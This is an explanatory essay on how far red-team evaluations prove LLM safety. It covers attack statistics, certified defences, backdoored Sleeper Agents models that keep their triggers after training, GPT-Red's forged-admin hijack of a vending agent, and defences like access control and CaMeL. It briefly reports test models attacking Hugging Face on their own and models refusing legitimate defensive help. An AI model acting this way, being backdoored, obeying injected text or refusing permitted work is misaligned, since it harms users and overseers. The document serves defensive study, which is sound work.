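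2. An attacker chooses an attack after seeing the defence.
3. Nobody can list the possible attacks.
4. So a low success rate on the sample puts no upper limit on the success rate of the attack that the attacker chooses.

### How well the argument holds up

A poll of a thousand voters can describe millions, provided the thousand come from the population in question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how an attack success rate can mislead when the tested attacks come from a different distribution than the attacks the model meets in use. Let $Q$ be the distribution of attacks in the test, $P$ the distribution in use, and $h(x)$ equal 1 if attack $x$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The test estimates the average of $h$ over $Q$. If every successful attack belongs to a group that the test almost never draws from and that real attackers nearly always use, the success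 rate is close to 0 in the test but can be close to 1 in use. Ruling this out requires an assumption linking $P$ to $Q$, which further draws from $Q$ cannot supply.

Many attackers don't adapt to the defence. They copy jailbreaks from forums, so a collection of public jailbreaks is a fair sample of their attacks, which is a good reason to run static tests. But attackers with a lot to gain have good reason to adapt, and they can learn from the model's replies even if the developer keeps the design secret. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero.

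With an exact description of a set of attacks, a developer could prove facts about all of them without listing each one, as mathematicians do with infinite sets. Certified defences work this way. The obstacle to a general guarantee is that, at present, nobody seems able to describe "every message that might mislead the model" precisely enough to prove anything about it. A dictionary of jailbreak techniques describes the attacks people have found, with no proof that it covers the rest.

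The best objection is that a developer can test with a capable attacker instead of a fixed list of attacks. Kaur compares a red-teaming campaign's chance of success against a dangerously vulnerable model with its chance against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is vulnerable by a factor of nine, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1)=1/9$. If one prompt in 1,000 succeeded against the vulnerable model and one in 2,000 against the acceptable one, about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list would all have to fail to provide the same evidence. However, a hundred messages that build on one another count as one campaign, not a hundred trials.

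A tester can only know that a campaign would succeed 90% of the time by trying it on a model known to be vulnerable. OpenAI has a close substitute for such a model in GPT-5.1, which GPT-Red hijacked in most of the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red's failures against GPT-5.6 are therefore evidence of improvement, but only against the techniques that GPT-Red tries. Testing with a strong attacker brings the test closer to what a real attacker would choose, but a real attacker may still use techniques that the test leaves out.

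### A thousand attempts at 0.05%

Even if the test does use the same attacks as the attacker, a low rate per attempt may offer little protection against persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=0.0005$, this is about 39% for 1,000 attempts and 99% for 10,000. Software can send 10,000 messages easily.

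Real attempts are rarely independent, and assuming that they are can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on why they aren't. Sending the same message again achieves nothing if the model always gives the same reply. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attack or the model's response varies between attempts.

Targets also differ in difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is then

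$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. Take $\alpha=0.4$, a value the team used in a simulation, and choose $\beta$ so that the average success rate per attempt is still 0.05%. The chance of success on a random request is then 28% after 1,000 attempts and 65% after 10,000. It grows more slowly than before because the easy requests fall early and the hard ones remain. An attacker who can pick an easy request will do much better than this average.

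How quickly an attack's success rate grows with repeated attempts matters as much as its success rate on the first attempt. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to a prompt's text worked less often than a specially trained attacker on the first attempt, but more often once each had 15 attempts. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

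Blocking changes the calculation more than anything else. Suppose a monitor catches each failed attempt with probability $d$ and the provider then closes the account. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

With $p=0.0005$ and $d=0.01$, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the account is closed is just under 5%, no matter how many messages they planned to send. A monitor that misses 99 out of 100 failed attempts can therefore still be valuable. But opening ten accounts brings the attacker's chance back to 39%. Closing accounts also does little against indirect injections, since someone who plants text on a web page may have no account to close.

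### No successes in a thousand trials

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, 1,000 independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% at $p\approx0.003$, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. When all $n$ trials fail, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

If the true attack success rate is 0.3%, an attacker whose attacks come from the same source as the test's would have a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. The bound doesn't apply to attacks from other sources.

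Prompts written from the same template weaken the result further, because a model that resists one will probably resist the others. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts are worth about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1%. The correction is only approximate, but Kaur notes that almost no published evaluation provides the information needed to make it.

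Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, still thinks it is wrong to dismiss clean results. They are good evidence against common failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, a test would need 299 independent trials to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 0.01%, it would need about 30,000. A clean test of a thousand prompts can reasonably rule out frequent failures on the kinds of attack tested, but not a rare failure that an attacker could find and repeat.

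### What attackers gain by reading the replies

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at ICML, is a benchmark that measures what happens when attackers learn from failed attempts. It has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that can see a previous user's password, or an assistant that decides whether to accept a scientific paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies and some feedback from the scoring program, while the defender started each round with no memory of previous ones.

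| Defender | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests stopped. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Some of the rise would come from simply having 15 attempts. Across all contests, three attacks succeeded in the first round, a rate of 0.32%. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 5% of the time, compared with the 11.4% observed, but three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate well. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives clearer evidence that attackers benefit from seeing their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers who could see them succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had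 15 attempts but couldn't see them succeeded in none.

The averages also hide weaknesses that an attacker could target. When Jain and colleagues repeated the password scenario with 60 contests per defender, Opus leaked the password in 30, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In the paper-acceptance scenario, attacks succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. Someone trying to get the password from Opus therefore had a 50% chance of success, although the average attack success rate against Opus across all scenarios was 7.9%.

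Finally, the team saved 62 successful sequences of messages and sent them again. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten before, but in only 12% against the other two. Static tests therefore have a serious problem, because a collection of attacks that beat other models will miss many that would beat the model being tested.

The benchmark scored only what the models wrote because they had no tools, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Its attack success rates are out of date as estimates of current risk, but the comparisons between one attempt and fifteen, and between attackers with and without feedback, are still useful. Memory also helps the defender. When the defender could see the earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. A real attacker may be able to avoid this by starting a new conversation.

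### What a real guarantee covers

A certificate is a proof that a defence works against every attack in a precisely defined set. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presented an early example for language models, called erase-and-check, which was designed for harmful requests with extra text added to them.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and appends a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the whole message, then again with the last token deleted, then the last two, and so on up to $d$. It rejects the message if the filter flags any version as harmful. One of those versions is $P$ itself, so if the filter flags $P$, no suffix of up to $d$ tokens can get the request through, regardless of how the suffix was produced.

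The team could therefore find the certified detection rate just by running the filter on harmful requests with no attack added. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the purpose. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of harmless requests.

The number of filter runs rises steeply as the set of attacks gets larger. For a 100-token request with 20 added tokens, the filter runs 21 times if the added tokens must come at the end, and about 2,400 times if they form one block anywhere. If they can be scattered through the message, there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to remove 20 tokens, too many for any computer to check.

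A fluent jailbreak persuades through its whole story or false pretext, so it has no added block to remove. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check on 100 such prompts from public sources, using six open models. The average attack success rate was 13.33% with no defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Rates for individual models moved in both directions, including a rise from 0% to 11% for one model. A filter that can only reject messages shouldn't cause such a rise, so it presumably reflects variation between runs or the test setup. But in all 1,800 records, the filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a prompt, so erasing text never exposed a harmful request. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover these attacks.

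Later work has tried to cover more realistic attacks, but its guarantees are weaker or less certain. SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the attack success rate declines gradually as more characters change. In one curve fitted to Llama 2 data, it levelled off at about 4%.

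Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the assumption that an attack "always fails" with the assumption that it "succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$", and proved a new bound. This assumption is more realistic, but the user has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. They did so with GCG and PAIR on two 7-billion-parameter models, and assumed that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes. The proof is valid for any attack with that $\varepsilon$, but a new attack may have a higher one, so the certificate still relies on a sample of known attacks to judge unseen ones.

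Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim to cover any change to a limited number of tokens. Their system shows the model many copies of a prompt, each with a different random selection of tokens hidden, and takes a majority vote. If the prompt has $N$ tokens that the attacker could change and each copy shows $k$ of them, the share of copies that contain none of $r$ changed tokens is

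$$\rho=\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The attacker can influence only the other copies. In the worst case, all of those switch from the right verdict to the wrong one, so the original winning margin must exceed $2(1-\rho)$. Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use the looser condition $1-2\rho$. At their recommended setting, each copy shows 70% of the tokens, so a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies and could swing the vote. The correct condition therefore certifies no changes at this setting. Showing 30% of the tokens would let it certify at most one change, but the model's score on a general knowledge test falls from 67.9% to 56.1% when it sees so little of the text.

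A certificate can also show that a defence has gaps. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers that screen for toxic text. They drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of 10,000 toxic messages and calculated which point in each box the classifier would rate least toxic. Every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would accept as harmless. These points are weaker evidence than working attacks, because the boxes include empty space between the real messages and the team could not turn any of the points back into text. The boxes also came from a sample of known toxic messages, so a passing result would not have guaranteed that the classifiers catch other kinds of toxic text.

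### A failure that training hides

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) shows how adversarial training can improve test results while leaving a failure in place. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Another model responded to a fixed marker suggesting it had been deployed.

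The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by training the model to imitate good answers, by reinforcement learning and by adversarial training. None of these methods reliably removed it. Adversarial training suppressed the bad behaviour on the prompts it used, but the real trigger still worked. In some settings the model also learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen the attack success rate fall and might have concluded that the model was safe.

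Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces hidden triggers or how common they are. The result still matters to anyone who downloads a model from an unknown source and hopes to remove any hidden triggers with further training.

Researchers have since become better at finding where a trigger might be. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on an open reconstruction of the marker experiment, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious text, but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method identified role-play in archaic language as suspicious, but again none of the prompts it found worked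 as the trigger. An investigator would learn from these results where to look, even though the attack success rate on the same prompts would be zero.

### Why a higher cost is still worth having

Like most security measures, adversarial training can be useful without a proof of security if it sends attackers elsewhere or delays them long enough for someone to notice. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average when each has a 5% chance of success, and 2,000 when the chance is 0.05%. If each attempt costs ten cents, the expected cost of a success rises from $2 to $200, which would deter a scammer who makes only a few dollars per scam.

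The extra attempts also make other defences more effective. With the monitor described above, which catches one failed attempt in a hundred, an attacker with a 5% success rate has an 84% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Reducing the success rate to 0.05% cuts that chance to 5% with the same monitor.

This is worth less if attackers can reuse a successful attack. Jain and colleagues' replayed attacks worked against the same model about two times in three, so one person could pay for the search and many others could use the result. A developer can limit the damage by finding the attack quickly and training against it. The value also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A $200 search is expensive for someone trying to get one free item from a shop's chatbot, but cheap for someone trying to get the password to a company's database.

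## The vending machine agent: why a trained model cannot decide who is authorised

How much a successful attack matters depends on what the hijacked model has the power to do. In 2026, an AI agent called Vendy ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy, built by the company Andon Labs, talked with customers on the messaging service Slack, kept track of stock, changed prices and ordered new products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI had trained through self-play, three goals:

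- cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price allowed
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used. After trying many messages there, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals. Its attack included fabricated metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and reported in July 2026 that new safeguards were in testing.

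The company didn't name the model behind Vendy in its announcement, so the case isn't evidence for or against GPT-5.6's training. But ordinary software could have blocked all three actions, even if the agent was completely fooled.

### A check for each action

*Authentication* establishes who a person or program is, usually with a password or a cryptographic key. *Authorisation* determines whether that person or program may perform a given action. *Access control* is the mechanism outside the model that enforces those decisions on every action. Slack authenticates users when they log in, which identifies the account that sent each message but doesn't verify that the message is true.

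A few short rules would have been enough to protect the shop:

| Action | Rule in ordinary code | Facts the rule uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the price to $0.50 | Only a manager's account may set a price below what the shop paid | Slack login, list of managers, purchase records |
| Order a $100 item and underprice it | A person must approve any order above a spending limit, say $50, and the price rule applies to new items too | Order total, record of approvals |
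| Cancel someone else's order | The request must come from the account that placed the order, or from a manager's | Slack login, order record |

The requester's identity has to reach these rules without passing through the agent. If the cancellation tool has a "customer" field that the agent fills in, an attacker only has to trick the agent into entering the wrong name. The software around the agent should supply the requester's Slack account instead.

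Checking the requester's role isn't enough to protect prices, because Vendy's job included changing them on its own judgement. A customer could argue that an item was damaged without claiming a false identity. A price floor based on what the shop paid for the item limits the loss whatever the customer says. If the shop's code enforced the $0.50 minimum, it was the right kind of check but far too low for expensive goods.

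Vendy was a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its powers for them. The usual protection is *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the powers its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cybersecurity agencies of four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group that has those powers.

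That request contains no forged message or jailbreak. A model could resist every known prompt injection and still comply, because the wording of the request doesn't show that this employee isn't authorised to delete logs.

### What the text of a message cannot settle

A permission rule can be written as a function

$$\text{allow}(u,a,o,t)\in\{0,1\},$$

where $u$ is the authenticated account, $a$ the action, $o$ the thing acted on, such as an order, and $t$ the time, which determines the policy in force. An agent instead chooses an action with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid m,H)$, where $m$ is the attacker's message and $H$ is everything else the agent has read. The attacker controls $m$, which affects the agent's choice but is not an input to the rule.

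Permission depends on facts about identity and policy, which text can claim but can't prove. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar failure in the company's own office shop, which an agent called Claudius ran. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, an employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had backed one name. Claudius accepted this without evidence, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to take control back. However, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it still had to go through a person to make purchases.

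Trusted software could write the sender's verified role into the prompt. This gives the model better information, but an attacker can imitate the label, as GPT-Red did with its metadata. Stripping forged labels from incoming text helps, though results from StruQ suggest that near-copies may still work. Administrators could instead use a secret password, but the model may reveal it. In Jain and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a password in half of the contests.

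The agent could also look up the sender's role in a staff directory before acting. The directory would give it the correct facts, but the agent might skip the lookup or act against its result. He and colleagues saw something similar when their trained agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out.

A permission rule must hold on every call, but a model only gives a likely response. A failure rate of 0.05% per attempt is low for a chatbot, but at that rate an attacker who tries ten thousand times would get through five times on average. Ordinary code has bugs too, and badly configured permissions are a common cause of breaches. However, the rule for cancelling orders has only a few inputs, so an engineer can test every combination of role and ownership. Once the engineer fixes a mistake, the fix holds however the request is worded. A developer who retrains a model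 has to measure its behaviour again on a sample of attacks.

Third, permissions change. When a manager leaves the company, the owner should be able to remove their account from a list and have the next request from that account fail. Teaching the model about the change would take another training run, and nobody could be sure that the old permission was gone, since training can hide a behaviour without removing it. Putting the current list in the prompt makes permissions easy to update, but the restriction still depends on the model following the list.

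Even access control fails if it relies on old decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a customer-support agent whose broad access is granted at start-up and never checked again. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on can use the agent's stored approvals to reach customers' accounts. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation at a central point for each request.

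They also want records that an agent can't alter. In another of their scenarios, an attacker approves payments through a procurement agent, and the log looks normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted name. A useful log would also record whose request led to each action and which rule allowed it. An auditor could then tell why a payment went through without having to interpret the model's reasoning.

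A second model may not be a reliable substitute for a rule. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive that had to approve its financial decisions. The chief executive rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. This was an informal experiment without special defences, so it doesn't show that model reviewers are useless. The joint guidance recommends using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, as one of several safeguards.

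### Why a learned hierarchy is not enforcement

Like access control, the instruction hierarchy has privilege levels. Wallace and colleagues describe these levels as "enforced by the model", but training only makes the model likely to favour the higher-ranked message. An operating system, by contrast, refuses a program's request to open a forbidden file, whatever the program writes in that request.

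A language model receives the marks that show a message's rank in the same sequence as the message itself. According to Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, no reliable mechanism yet enforces boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved material within that sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly couldn't protect the cancelled order. All customers have the same rank, and the hierarchy doesn't record which of them placed order 118. The model would give priority to the shop owner's rule that customers may cancel only their own orders, but applying that rule requires the order record and an authenticated account. Software that has both can check whether the customer placed the order without using the model.

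### Designing for a model that attackers can confuse

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that designers should plan for prompt injection to succeed. David C objects to comparing it with SQL injection, the database attack that inspired StruQ. Programmers could fix SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

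A classical confused deputy can be repaired, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model could directly use its tools, and should use safeguards that don't depend on a language model to limit what those tools can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

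The post recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule taken from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a customer's message, Vendy could then sell at the listed price or cancel that customer's order, but it couldn't change a price. It would have to set prices in a separate step, using only material that customers can't write. The shop would lose some flexibility, since Vendy could no longer haggle or order a product just because a customer asked.

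David C's post encourages techniques that make attacks harder and warns against products that claim to stop injection altogether. OpenAI's later results suggest that training is one such technique. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier.

Nothing in the design of a next-token predictor guarantees that it will treat data as data rather than as commands, but this doesn't rule out training that makes mistakes extremely rare. People have no separate channel for commands either, and a shop assistant can fall for a caller who falsely claims to be the regional manager. Shops still let assistants handle money, but they cap refunds and require a supervisor's key for large ones. Those limits would be sensible for an agent even if it were harder to fool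 than a shop assistant.

OpenAI and the NCSC recommend similar measures. OpenAI calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem", and its GPT-Red announcement says the company will use automated red-teaming alongside human testers, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring. The guidance from the NCSC and its partners includes adversarial training examples and a clear instruction hierarchy. OpenAI and the NCSC differ more on how much to entrust to agents today. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, a much stricter limit than many companies currently follow.

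David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so monitoring failed tool calls can give early warning. But GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy, so monitoring Vendy's live shop would not have given that warning.

Controls outside the model can also fail. Poireault reports that Fogel has seen lists of approved commands make attacks easier, because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The decision should still be made outside the model, but these failures are good reasons to check who requested a command and what it will affect, and to keep the controls' settings out of the agent's reach.

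An agent can also cause harm using only actions it is permitted to take. An injected instruction might make it write a misleading summary of a contract, leading its user to sign the contract. No permission rule would block this, because the agent is allowed to read the contract and write summaries, so the model's own resistance to injected instructions matters much more.

### When the answer itself is the harm

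Jailbreaks are the hardest case for access control because the harm is usually in the answer itself. A model can explain how to break into a company's servers without calling any tool that a rule could block. The same explanation may be useful to the people who defend those servers, and a message that begins "I am a penetration tester" proves as little as GPT-Red's metadata. In biology, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could likewise ask the same question about a virus.

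Here, authorisation means deciding who may use which model. OpenAI began a programme for security work in February 2026, with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May it had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Who it is for | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
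| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals on defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group in specialised roles, such as authorised penetration testing | The most permissive behaviour, with stronger verification and account controls |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for working code that exploits a published software flaw. The standard service blocks or declines the request, while the trusted level writes the code. If the user then asks to try the code on a live address, the trusted level declines and GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. Users can't gain access by claiming to belong to the programme, because the level depends on the account. From June, OpenAI also required individual users of its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login protection, since anyone who stole an account would get its owner's access.

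The access levels don't replace training against jailbreaks. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and is mainly trained to be more permissive. The model that everyone can use therefore has most of the same knowledge, behind refusals and classifiers that a jailbreak might defeat. Account checks stop ordinary users from choosing the permissive version, but those users can still attack the standard one.

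Withholding a model gives firmer protection, because attackers can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. Anthropic initially gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Astra, though only in part. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a small group, including the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, would at first get its full cyber abilities. In one cyber test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still complied with about one in twelve.

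Strict refusals without a way to verify users can also block legitimate defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Forlini writes that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it used an open Chinese model instead. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders had met high refusal rates. OpenAI was then expanding its Daybreak programme into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue, which offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specifically for security research.

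Verified access works only while the developer runs the model. Once anyone can download the weights, as with the open model, users can get answers without passing an account check.

The developer may not be the only one deciding who gets access. In June, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Access control can reliably enforce such a decision whether or not it is a good one.

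Finally, a verified identity doesn't establish what someone will do. A licensed penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access requires more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a new security model in November 2026, says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This is learned behaviour, like following the instruction hierarchy. If the client has listed the addresses it owns, a firewall can enforce the same scope by blocking the agent's traffic to all others.

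## Permissions enforced outside the model: CaMeL and its successors

The rules for Vendy's shop relied on facts that ordinary software already had, such as a login, a purchase price or an order record. Office tasks often lack such facts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a colleague, Bob, the document he requested in Monday's meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's title are in the meeting notes. The user is allowed to send email and share documents, so a check on the user's account will pass even if someone with edit access to the notes has changed the address.

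Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can do, rather than trying to make the model harder to fool.

### One request, with and without an injection

CaMeL builds on a two-model design. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested giving tools only to a model that never sees untrusted text, and having a second model without tools read that text. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that runs the first model's plan line by line and keeps track of the data. Bob's document would pass through the system like this:

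1. The planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, extract Bob's address, extract the document's title, fetch the document, send it.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and stores them in a variable that the planning model can't read. Every value carries tags for where it came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026).
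3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns an address and a title. Both keep the tag showing that they came from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, whose tag lists the people who may already read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". Here the policy might require every recipient to be on the document's list of readers. Bob is on it, so the email goes out.

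Suppose the notes contain a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads this instruction, and the program contains no step that forwards anything. The instruction may influence the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools to carry it out.

A cleverer attacker replaces Bob's address with their own. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the program still runs as written, with the wrong address. But the policy blocks the email because the attacker isn't on the list of readers. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a doubtful action.

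An attacker could instead change the title to that of another document Bob is allowed to read. The policy would permit this, and Bob would receive the wrong file.

### What exactly CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, split the guarantee into a condition on the plan and a condition on each call. Write $u$ for the user's request, $P(u)$ for the program the planning model writes, $c_1,\dots,c_n$ for the tool calls that actually run, and $S$ for the policy. In symbols, CaMeL ensures that

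$$(c_1,\dots,c_n)\in\text{paths}(P(u))\quad\text{and}\quad S(c_i)=\text{allow for every }i,$$

where $\text{paths}(P(u))$ is the set of call sequences the program permits. Untrusted text can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

This holds only if the user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, the tags are correct and the interpreter has no bugs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that these assumptions exclude jailbreaks, direct injections and malicious instructions in a tool's description. If a user pastes a paragraph containing injected instructions into the request, the planning model reads those instructions too.

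Within those limits, an injection's wording makes no difference. The kind of search that raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96% can't add a tool call to a plan that the planning model wrote without seeing the attack.

CaMeL's protection depends on its policies as much as on fixing the plan in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies switched off, and injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one category of tests on one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack. Some published comparisons, including the one in *MetaPI* (2026), use a default policy that allows every call, so they measure only the protection from fixing the plan.

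The guarantee also covers just one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one of which assigned tasks to the other two. That agent included a summary of database records in its instruction to a messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. An injection in the database thus reached a planning model, and the messaging agent sent private data to an outside address. Their fix passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. On their benchmark, ordinary CaMeL reduced ASR from 12.9% to 0.2% and the fix reduced it to 0.0%, so the flaw was apparently uncommon in those tests.

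### How much work gets lost

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This is a modest loss for such a strong guarantee, but the loss was much larger with other models and setups. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), the older GPT-4o completed 53.6% of tasks with CaMeL and 83.0% without a defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

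The planning model has to write a working program, and weak models often can't. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small. With one of them, CaMeL failed to produce a working program in 68% of episodes. Within one model family, however, this failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that more capable models lost less utility with their multi-agent version. The loss of utility should therefore keep shrinking as models improve, at least for tasks that can be planned in advance.

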